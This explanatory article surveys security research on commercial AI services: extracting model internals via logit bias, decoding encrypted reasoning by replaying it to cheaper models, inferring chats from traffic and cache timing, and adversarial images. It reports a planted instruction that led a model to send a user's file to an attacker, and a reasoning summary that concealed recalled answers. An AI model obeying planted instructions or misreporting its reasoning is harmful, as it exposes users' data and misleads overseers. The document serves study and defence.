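OpenAI's 2026 API reference still lists log-probabilities and logit bias, with the same bias range of −100 to 100. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support depends on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, lists both settings as unsupported on reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers reasoning levels from low to max and no option to turn reasoning off, so the restriction probably covers that model too. The inputs the attack needs are therefore no longer available on the most valuable models,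 mainly because vendors changed what they sell.

Some models still return log-probabilities. After OpenAI's change, a customer noted in the forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that OpenAI's API could return the top 20 instead of the top five. If logit bias doesn't affect these log-probabilities, they don't reveal the hidden dimension in the way described above, because the attacker needs the same few thousand tokens each time and the top 20 differ from prompt to prompt. But they can leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a model's top 20 logits alone were enough to predict details of the input that the user had not asked about, with better-than-chance accuracy.

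Where logit bias still works, the search based on the chosen token remains possible in principle. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that it can reveal more than the 2024 attacks did. Those attacks recovered only the differences between logits, but the search can also recover the logits themselves, because computers round larger numbers more coarsely. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as those just below it. A bias that pushes a logit past 32 therefore makes the result coarser, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The attacker can work out the logit by finding the bias at which this happens.

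Chen and Gong recovered the complete last layer of a 260,000-parameter model, again up to an unknown G, using only the tokens the model chose. The attack took about 1.4 million one-token replies for a vocabulary of 512 and a hidden dimension of 64. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias removed the extra leak, though it still exposes the differences between logits. They ran everything on their own servers, where the logits for a prompt stayed the same from one query to the next. When Finlayson and colleagues tested OpenAI's API, the logits for a prompt varied between queries. An attacker there would first have to work out which copy of the model had answered, without the log-probabilities that Finlayson and colleagues used to tell the copies apart.

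## Replay tests on encrypted reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The newest reasoning models mostly don't offer the settings that the logit attacks relied on, but their APIs give customers an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning. In 2026 researchers recovered the reasoning text by sending the encrypted copy to a weaker model from the same vendor, without breaking the encryption.

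### Why vendors hide the reasoning and then hand it over

A reasoning model works through a problem in words before it answers, trying approaches and checking results. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers never see this text. They get at most a summary written by a different model, although they pay for every token of the original.

The vendors mainly worry about distillation, which means training one model on the output of a better one. Reasoning is better training material than answers alone because it shows the steps. Panfilov and colleagues cite *How to steal reasoning without reasoning traces* (2026), in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used only the answers and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to reconstruct what its reasoning might have been. A small open model trained on the reconstructions scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained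 on the answers alone.

Reasoning can also contain things that the answer leaves out. A model may write out harmful details that it then withholds from the answer, or repeat a customer's password while reasoning about how to handle it. Vendors hesitate to train this out because doing so could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, for instance after it has used a tool. Many applications resend the whole conversation with every request, so the vendor doesn't have to store it. Storing the reasoning would cost money, and some customers have arranged for the vendor to store nothing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum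 thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, lists these customers as an example of those who need encrypted reasoning. Their software keeps the encrypted block and sends it back with the next message.

### What the encryption protected

The vendors use authenticated encryption, which scrambles the text so that only someone with the secret key can read it. It also attaches a tag, a short code computed from the contents and the key. When a block comes back, the vendor recomputes the tag, and if anyone has changed a single character, the tags don't match and the API rejects the block.

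The tag can also cover information about where a block belongs, such as the customer's account or the conversation. The vendors apparently left this out, so anyone who had a valid block could reuse it in a different account or conversation, even though nobody could forge a new one.

In May 2026, Matthew Green's replays of encrypted reasoning worked in other customers' accounts. He reports in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI's blocks also worked across different models, while Claude models were more restrictive. He inferred that each vendor probably used a single key for all its customers. Separate keys for each account would have made his replays fail, but the vendors had not published their designs, so this remains an inference.

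Green could not read the blocks at will. When he asked a model to think about a secret without revealing it, the model that received the block in a new session mostly did not reveal it either. He suspected that some request would get a model to reveal such secrets, and published partly so that someone else could look for it.

### Using a weaker model as the decoder

Panfilov and colleagues succeeded by changing which model received the block. Vendors train their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and may add filters that catch it in the output. Cheaper models from the same vendor often have weaker defences. The attack took three steps:

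1. Ask the strong model a question and keep the encrypted block that comes back.
2. Send the unaltered block to a cheaper model from the same vendor, as if it were that model's own earlier reasoning.
3. Get the cheaper model to copy the reasoning into its visible answer.

In the second step, the vendor's own server decrypted the block so the cheaper model could read it. Nobody asked the strong model to reveal anything, so safeguards that monitored only that model would have detected nothing unusual.

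The attack depended on the cheaper model being able to read the stronger one's blocks. The team tested this in July 2026 with six models from each vendor:

| Vendor | Which models could read which reasoning | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every Claude model could read the others' reasoning | Only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could read one another's reasoning and that of the three older models | Each older model could read only its own |
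| Google | Every Gemini model could read the others' reasoning | None |

This method could not recover the reasoning of Fable 5, the most capable Claude model in the test. OpenAI's restriction was less effective against the attack because it only stopped old models from reading new blocks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the new models, could still read blocks from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest.

The effort varied by vendor. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied out the reasoning of all the other Claude models in the team's main test in response to one fixed request. With Luna, the team had to vary its requests and try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 long pieces of reasoning at Haiku's prices would cost about $720. Anyone who collected encrypted blocks that other people had published would not have to pay for the original answers.

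The team also used the recovered text to look for signs that other companies had already trained on Claude's reasoning. They gave Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a problem as the start of its own reasoning, then let it continue. On 29 of 30 problems, this made Kimi's best-matching answers share more words and short phrases with Claude's. Another open model, Inkling, showed no comparable change. The researchers say this can't establish that Kimi was distilled from Claude, and the sample was small.

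### Checking the recovered text by its length

Vendors charge for reasoning by the token, so their APIs report how many tokens the hidden text contains, and the researchers could compare this with the length of the text they recovered. For 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, they counted the tokens in each recovered text by sending it as ordinary input to the model that had produced the original. In their summary for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of recovered to billed tokens of 1.00 for all three vendors. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. The recovered texts were about five times as long as the official summaries.

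If a cheaper model had invented the reasoning, it would have had to guess the right length hundreds of times, for problems that took very different amounts of reasoning. But a match in length doesn't show that every word is right. Changing a digit or a variable name may leave the length the same, and an omission in one place can cancel out a repetition in another.

The recovered text provides a separate check on whether the models could read the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning from ClawBench, a public test in which AI agents carry out online tasks for an invented person. For both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the recovered text included that person's email address. A model that could not read the blocks would have had no source for it. The vendors could confirm the result by comparing the recovered texts with the originals, as OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions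 of its models, but the paper reports no such confirmation.

Some recovered texts differed from the official summaries in substance as well as length. On one math competition problem, Opus 4.8 recognized the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before working anything out. The summary described a derivation from the start and did not mention that the model had recalled the answer.

### Secrets in published logs

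Developers often publish logs of AI agents' work so that others can study or repeat it. These logs can include the encrypted blocks, which the developers can't read. Because the blocks worked in any account, the researchers could decode them.

The researchers collected 6,708 sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and the AI platform Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks. A language model flagged possible secrets and personal details, and a second check removed placeholders and other false alarms. By this count, 328 sessions (4.9%) leaked at least one sensitive item. That figure appears to include benchmark runs, in which agents handled the details of fictional people.

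After removing duplicates and benchmark runs, the team had 704 items from real users' sessions:

| Type of item | Found in the reasoning | Absent from the visible chat |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens and private keys | 31 | 3 |
| Names, addresses and other personal details | 204 | 13 |
| File or repository paths | 279 | 24 |
| Other | 95 | 11 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

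The total overstates the leak. File and repository paths are the largest group, though the instructions for the second check classed file paths as harmless. Some may have remained in the count because the check could judge several values together and kept them all if one was a real secret. The check also counted any key with the right form, even one marked as cancelled in the log, and the researchers do not report testing whether the keys worked. They deleted the secrets after counting them.

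Most of the items were also in the readable part of the log, so a stranger could have found them without decoding anything. The other 64, including 11 API keys and two passwords, could be found only by decoding, which makes them the clearest evidence of harm from the flaw itself. Some users may have deleted these items from the visible text before publishing, and in other cases they may have come from the model's stored memory of earlier work.

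Even careful users could leak secrets this way. When a user asked an agent to remove private information from a session, the agent often listed that information in its reasoning. The visible log then no longer showed the information, but the encrypted block contained a new copy.

Encrypted blocks could carry instructions as well as secrets. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction in a block, and GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a script that sent the user's presentation to an attacker's server.

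### Possible repairs and their costs

The vendors saw little danger in Green's findings but acted on the later report, and by August 2026 the attack no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues describe several ways to fix the weakness, each with a drawback.

The easiest defense is to include the customer's account when calculating the tag, so the vendor can check that a returned block belongs to the account that sent it. This requires no storage and stops strangers from decoding published logs, but a competitor can still use its own account to extract reasoning that it paid to generate.

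Tying each encrypted reasoning block to its conversation makes replay harder. The researchers propose giving each block a fingerprint computed from the account, the conversation and the previous block. If a conversation has blocks A, B and C, then C's fingerprint depends on B, and the vendor rejects C if it arrives alone in a new conversation. An attacker could still replay A, B and C in order and ask a compatible model to copy them out. That attack would cost more and be easier to notice because it needs a whole conversation instead of one captured block.

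Honest customers also rearrange conversations. Their software may replace old messages with a summary to save space, try two continuations from the same point, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. A strict check would reject the blocks in all these cases, so the researchers suggest a looser one that confirms the order of the remaining blocks and lets a conversation branch.

Anthropic's version has some practical drawbacks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API for several of its newer models checks whether anything before a reasoning block has changed. If so, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the block. When the block is dropped, the model answers without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers who remove a secret from a conversation must also delete every reasoning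 block after the point where the secret first appeared.

A vendor could avoid the replay problem by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer only a random reference number. The customer would then have nothing to decode or leak. But the vendor would need a much larger database, and storing the reasoning would conflict with promises to keep no customer data. The second objection is weaker for some recent models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 already requires 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic makes an exception.

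None of these changes protects blocks that people have already published. To protect those, the vendor has to retire the old key and refuse anything encrypted with it, which also prevents customers from resuming saved work. The researchers propose a transition period in which customers could prove that an old session was theirs and receive new blocks.

Encryption also can't hide the reasoning from the model that has to continue it. Anyone who gets that model to repeat the reasoning can read it, however well the vendor protected the block in transit. The researchers therefore recommend training models to refuse such requests, and advise users never to rely on an encrypted block to keep a secret.

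## Private conversations inferred from network traffic and response times

Encryption hides the content of a chat with an AI assistant, but someone on the same Wi-Fi network or inside an internet provider can still see the size and arrival time of each data packet. Both depend on the text, so they can reveal information about it. Another customer of the same service can sometimes learn something about the chat without seeing the victim's traffic, because the service replies faster when it can reuse work it has already done.

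Researchers measured these leaks using their own accounts and scripted conversations, acting as both attacker and victim. They did not look for real attackers and report none. The lack of reports offers little reassurance about eavesdropping, because someone who only records traffic leaves nothing for a vendor to notice.

### Token lengths in streamed replies

Assistants usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Web encryption adds a roughly fixed amount of data to each message, so a longer token makes a larger packet. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found in *What Was Your Prompt?* that 11 of the 16 services they checked, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, revealed token lengths in this way.

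Take the reply "I need more details about your rash." Suppose each message contains the whole reply so far plus 100 bytes of other data. Most tokens include the space before the word, so "need" counts as five characters:

| New token | Message size | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| I | 101 | 1 |
| need | 106 | 5 |
| more | 111 | 5 |
| details | 119 | 8 |
| about | 125 | 6 |
| your | 130 | 5 |
| rash | 135 | 5 |
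| . | 136 | 1 |

The observer gets the sequence 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. The last 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" takes up two characters with its space. The observer can use these marks to divide a long reply roughly into sentences.

Many sentences fit any one sequence of lengths. Even an observer who knew everything in "She has a ____ and a ____" except a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun would have nearly 800,000 ways to fill the gaps. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model on more than half a million GPT-4 replies to turn lengths into likely sentences. A second model guessed each later sentence, using the previous guess as context. Assistants' stock phrases helped a great deal. When the team trained on ordinary web text instead of assistant replies, the attack recovered the topic of only 5% of opening sentences.

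With GPT-4's replies as training data, it recovered the topic of 54.5% of opening sentences and came very close to the wording of 28.9%. The paper's abstract gives these as shares of "responses", but for whole replies the figures were 38% and 5.5%. These tests used exact token lengths. Real traffic was messier, because services sometimes put several tokens in one message:

| Service | Topic of opening sentence recovered, best case | Average case |
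|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI's API | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 40.9% | 30.2% |

The test for whether the attack had inferred a topic was lenient. The team counted a guess as correct if a program rated its similarity to the original above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. One guess that passed said alcohol can harm "sleep patterns", when the assistant had written "liver function". An eavesdropper would learn that the conversation was about alcohol and health but would get the health problem wrong.

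### Reply speed as a clue to content

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, relied mainly on the gaps between packets. Vendors speed up large models with methods that save more time on predictable text. In one such method, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The system outputs the accepted tokens together, discards the draft from the first rejected token onward, and starts again from there. Predictable passages arrive in quick bursts because the large model accepts more of the draft.

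The two researchers could measure the effect of OpenAI's method, though they couldn't see which method it was. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time to answer easy and hard requests. GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones, such as writing a program.

The researchers first tried to tell apart two known requests, one for the first 50 numbers in order and one for 50 random numbers. They were right 94.7% of the time with GPT-3.5, but at first only 60% of the time with Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. They used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held, and correcting for this raised accuracy for Claude to 100%.

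In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, a classifier used the timing and size of the network traffic from a single reply to tell medical questions from programming questions. It was right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. It also correctly identified which of ten languages the conversation was in about half the time.

These timing patterns don't always last. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Accuracy on GPT-4 declined gradually, while accuracy on Claude held steady for the whole month.

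Carlini and Nasr also recovered secret numbers from prompts, but only on open models they ran themselves. The attacker in that experiment could make the victim's software add questions the attacker chose to the secret prompt and send it repeatedly, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary eavesdropper could recover.

### Picking out one topic from a large volume of traffic

A government or internet provider might want to know only who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted replies from 28 commercially hosted models could reveal this, using a question about the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to every model, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested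 them on 20 versions of the question kept out of training.

Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and recall, the share of conversations about that topic that it flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% against 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower against Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%.

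Nearly half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every target. They report that, for the same 17 models, the attack would find 5% to 20% of the targets with 100% precision.

The base rate matters because even a rare error adds up when almost every conversation is innocent. Imagine 100 target conversations among a million others, and a classifier that finds 20 of the 100:

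| Rate of false alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 427 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 781 | 1,280 | 1.5% |

The last two rows are relevant to *Whisper Leak* because its published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,343 background questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100% to 4.5%. There were none, but by a standard rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in n. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as 1 in 781.

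For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision drops from 100% when the classifier finds 20% of the targets to 10.5% when it finds half. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projection extrapolates from their test set and should be read conservatively. The experiment is good evidence that the traffic carries information about the topic, but it gives little support for the idea that someone monitoring a whole network could trust each alert.

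A real attacker might do better than the experiment, because the classifiers improved with more training data and an observer could wait for several suspicious conversations from the same person. However, the researchers tested only one topic, and few random Quora questions would resemble it closely, which may have made it easier to detect.

Later work has not settled how well traffic analysis would work in practice. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, correctly identified which of six kinds of request a user had made in 76.7% of cases, but they ran ten open models on their own server. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers traffic analysis as a way for companies to find AI agents that staff run without permission. It notes that the watcher needs a position on the network path and separately trained models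 for each agent and provider, and that even then the method gives only a probable answer.

### Padding, batching and steady sending

The simplest defence is padding, which adds a random amount of filler to each message so that its size no longer reveals the token's length. It uses more bandwidth and leaves the timing unchanged. When McDonald and Bar Or tested it on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet they judged that the remaining leak was probably no longer a practical risk. Even a high-scoring classifier can raise mostly false alarms when the conversations it targets are rare. In their main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on one model, but at a setting that found a tenth of the targets, a projected 2.3% of the conversations it flagged would be real targets. Several vendors have since added padding.

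Batching sends several tokens in each message, which hides individual lengths and leaves fewer gaps to time, but makes the text appear in jumps. In simulations, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models, but the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. *NetEcho* (2025) notes that an observer can group packets by arrival time and try to work out how many tokens each group contains. Sending the complete reply at once hides every token length, but the user has to wait for it.

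A vendor can also mix in dummy packets. This keeps the text flowing normally but doubles or triples the traffic. It lowered the score for GPT-4o mini by about five points.

Carlini and Nasr preferred a defense in which the server sends one message at fixed intervals, with an empty one if no token is ready. This hides the gaps between tokens that their attack measured, though an observer can still see how long the whole reply takes. With a message every 10 milliseconds, users would notice almost no delay, but bandwidth would rise by 50% to 300%. With one every 80 milliseconds, bandwidth would rise by less than 10%, and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later.

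### Timing another customer's cached prompt

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Many vendors store the results of this work in a cache and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the first token of the reply comes sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast first token can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt that began the same way.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for this with two accounts:

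1. The first account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters.
2. The second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and measures the time to the first token.
3. For comparison, the second account times a completely new random prompt.
4. The researchers collect 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

The random letters make it practically impossible that a stranger has already sent the same text. The test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the first account's prompt has no effect on the second account's waiting time. If that hypothesis is true, the two sets of timings come from the same distribution and differ only by chance.

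The team compared the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, at any moment, between the shares of replies that have arrived. If 80% of the matching prompts and 30% of the new ones have received a reply within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that moment is 0.5. The team rejected the null hypothesis only if a gap at least as large as the largest one it measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of about 0.3 is enough.

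"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports tests of 17 API providers in September and October 2024. Eight showed signs of caching, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. GPT-4o mini shared its cache only among accounts in the same organization, as OpenAI's documentation said, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did the same.

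A negative result from the timing test doesn't prove that a provider has no cache. The test found no difference in response times for DeepSeek's API, even though the API reported that it was reusing cached text.

An attacker must also already have the text they are looking for, such as a company's confidential instructions, because the test only shows whether someone has sent a prompt that starts with that particular long text. With prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens, the test's accuracy fell towards chance. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the signal also depends on the hardware and how busy the system is.

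Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time and failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token, and one wrong guess ruins every later step. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache.

### Shared caches behind a reseller

By late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches separate when customers used them directly. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, found that this failed when customers went through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many vendors' models through one account. OpenRouter forwards requests under its own credentials, so the vendor treats OpenRouter's customers as one organization. Every cross-account probe produced a cache hit on Groq, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI, and Fireworks showed a clear timing difference. When the two test accounts supplied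 their own vendor credentials, Fahey no longer detected any sharing.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked at 28 closed models that were among the most used on OpenRouter in the week to 1 August 2026. For 12 of them, one account could detect text that another account had sent. One model showed no cache sharing on the path they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the team did not test the other four. They used the number of cached tokens that the API reports with each reply, which is much less noisy than the reply's timing.

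With this cleaner signal, the researchers overcame the obstacle that had stopped Gu and colleagues, though only on a small problem. They planted eight secret words with one account and recovered all eight with another, comparing each guess against a second set of requests to cancel out the effect of their own probes. The attack started with the text that preceded the secret and only four options for each word. It took 258 requests, and the same procedure would have needed 98,370 if each word had 2,048 options.

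### What separate caches cost

Giving each customer a separate cache stops one customer from detecting another's prompts, but the vendor then has to process the same text again for each customer. Gu and colleagues expected this to add little computation, because different people rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) supports this for ordinary chat, reporting that most reuse comes from a customer's own conversation, where each new message is added to everything said before, and that this reuse reveals nothing to anyone else.

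Coding agents are different because every user of the same agent sends the same long instructions before their own request. Sun and colleagues estimated that fully separate caches would make such requests cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as they do with a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them would add 1.7% to 2.5%. The reseller would have to know exactly where the public part ends, since any private text before that point would remain exposed.

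Gu and colleagues also suggested delaying cached replies so that they take as long as new ones. The vendor would still save computation, but customers would no longer get faster replies. A delay alone would not have stopped Sun and colleagues, who read token counts instead of timing replies.

Resellers can't always give each customer a separate cache. OpenAI separates caches by organization, and a reseller can't simply create more organizations itself. Anthropic's own API separates caches by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organization. A reseller with more than 100 customers in one Anthropic organization therefore has to put some of them in the same cache, unless customers bring their own credentials or Anthropic offers a finer division.

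## Controlled trials of altered images on commercial assistants

Someone who watches network traffic can only learn about a conversation, but an attacker who supplies a picture can change what an assistant tells its user, even if the user sees nothing odd about the picture.

Researchers have altered images for two purposes. Some try to make the assistant obey the image, for example by breaking its rules or following an order that its user never gave. Others try to make it misperceive the image, so that it sees a Rolex where the user sees a cheap watch and answers honestly about a Rolex. Images meant to be misperceived have transferred between models much more reliably than images meant to be obeyed.

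### Why commands hidden in pixels rarely transfer

In many assistants that accept pictures, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, an adapter converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Luke Bailey and colleagues used altered pictures to control open models, whose parts anyone can inspect.

To control a commercial model, a picture altered to attack an open model would have to transfer, meaning it would also have to work on models it wasn't prepared on. In 2024, two teams tested whether pictures that broke one open model's safety training also worked on others. Neither team found meaningful transfer, even though one had prepared its pictures on eight models at once. This was puzzling because written prompts that break one model's safety training often work on others.

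*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. Models trained on similar data learn to respond to inputs in similar ways, but they may store the same information differently. Attacks on the input can therefore transfer, while attacks that depend on how one model stores information usually can't.

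Suppose two models score how much a picture looks like a dog. The first stores a certain picture as (3, 1) and uses the first number as its score. The second stores the same picture as (1, 3) and uses the second number. Both give a score of 3, and they agree on every other picture. If an attacker changes the picture so that one model's score rises to 8, the other's also rises to 8. But if the attacker adds (5, 0) to the stored numbers in both models, the first model's score rises to 8 and the second's stays at 3.

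In general, let one model's score be w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is the list of weights that it applies to this representation. Another model can give identical scores with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Adding δ to the representation changes the scores by different amounts:

change in the attacked model = w·δ

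change in the other model = w·(Qδ)

These are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which is rarely true of an arbitrary Q. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the attack is as likely to lower the other model's score as to raise it. For the strongest attack of a given size, the average change in that score is zero, and the average magnitude of the change is about √(2/(πH)) of the change in the attacked model's score, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

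The team found the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Pixel changes that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others, but changes to a layer inside one classifier rarely fooled the rest. When they tampered with a language model's internal input, the attack hardly affected independently developed models, but it transferred among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model, which all had nearly identical internal representations.

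Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered picture is more like internal tampering than like a written prompt. The language model receives only the adapter's version of the pixels, and adapters differ from model to model. They found that no two models they compared had similar representations of a picture just after the adapter. When they altered the adapter's output directly, their attacks did transfer. This supports their explanation, but they tested only open models with adapters, and they acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

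Pictures meant to be misperceived do transfer, although the argument, taken literally, implies that they wouldn't. This is probably because such a picture only has to cause an error in the vision encoder. If the encoder represents a cheap watch as a Rolex, each assistant's own adapter and language model will process that representation correctly and report a Rolex. The attacker doesn't need to know how those two parts work, as long as different vendors' encoders represent pictures similarly.

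### The objective behind a misperceived picture

In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a commercial chatbot in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy later tried the same method on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026). It made them describe a scene of the attacker's choice in only 4% to 7% of attempts. Other methods worked far better against these newer models, so the low rate doesn't show that they are robust.

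Zhang and colleagues ran a broader set of trials, published in May 2026. They deliberately used a simple method, close to the one that Liu and colleagues had used on Clarifai in 2016, to show how little skill an attacker needs. The attacker chooses a source picture s, which people will see, and a target t, which the assistant should perceive. The target can be another picture or a phrase. The method then looks for an altered picture x that solves this problem:

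maximize Σ cos(f(x), f(t)), with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value i

The sum runs over several public CLIP models f, each of which turns a picture or phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity, cos, measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a cheap watch has the embedding (1, 0) and a Rolex has (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. If changing the pixels moves the cheap watch's embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity rises to 0.96.

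Summing the similarities favours pictures that mislead all the CLIP models. A picture that scores 0.6 on each of two models totals 1.2, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 totals only 1.0. As in the Clarifai attack, misleading several models makes the attack more likely to transfer.

The limit of 8/255 keeps the changes small. Digital pictures usually store each pixel's red, green and blue brightness as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attack may raise or lower each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The 2016 attacks on digit readers allowed changes of up to 30%.

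The researchers found the picture by moving every colour value slightly in the direction that raised the total similarity, bringing any that had passed the limit back within it, and repeating this 15,000 times. They also transformed the picture as they went, which helps the attack transfer.

### Photographs judged fake and people misidentified

Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic, for 40 trials per model. In a separate test, they used the 90 celebrity portraits described earlier, each altered to pass for another celebrity.

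| Model | Historical photographs judged fake | Attacker's chosen person named | Real person not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | excluded | excluded |
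| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The researchers excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude from the portrait test because those models decline to identify people in pictures.

The models may instead have labeled the historical photographs fake because they detected the tampering. ChatGPT described the moon landing image as apparently altered or synthetic, which was correct, since the researchers had altered it. In another test, the researchers showed assistants a portrait and its altered copy side by side. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all identified them as two different people. But when the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, the assistants picked the right one from its visible noise. Altering the historical photographs to match a neutral phrase would have shown how much the "fake news" target mattered, but the paper reports no such control.

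Noise is a much weaker explanation for the portrait results, because it would not lead a model to name the person the attacker had chosen. The last column is less informative because the paper gives no results for the unaltered portraits, so some of those failures might have happened anyway. The attack also worked better when the person pictured and the chosen person were the same gender.

The team altered a screenshot of a *New York Times* article on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki to match a picture of Elon Musk. Five of the six models tested identified the man as Musk in every attempt, although the article named Ahn. The five included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which usually decline to identify people and had refused when the screenshot was of an article about a drug arrest.

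Mistakes about medicine and food could do more harm. When given the altered photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, five models each said in all five attempts that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug and gave a warning. In single demonstrations with altered images, Grok recommended eating a death cap made to resemble an oyster mushroom and gave a recipe for a pufferfish made to resemble a rockfish.

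Looking the picture up online may not help. When the team altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

### Product recommendations

In the shopping trials, the attacker was a seller who wanted an assistant to recommend a poor product. Zhang and colleagues showed the models a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock. All the models recommended the G-Shock at first, but they all chose the $50 watch after the researchers altered its picture to match a Rolex Submariner.

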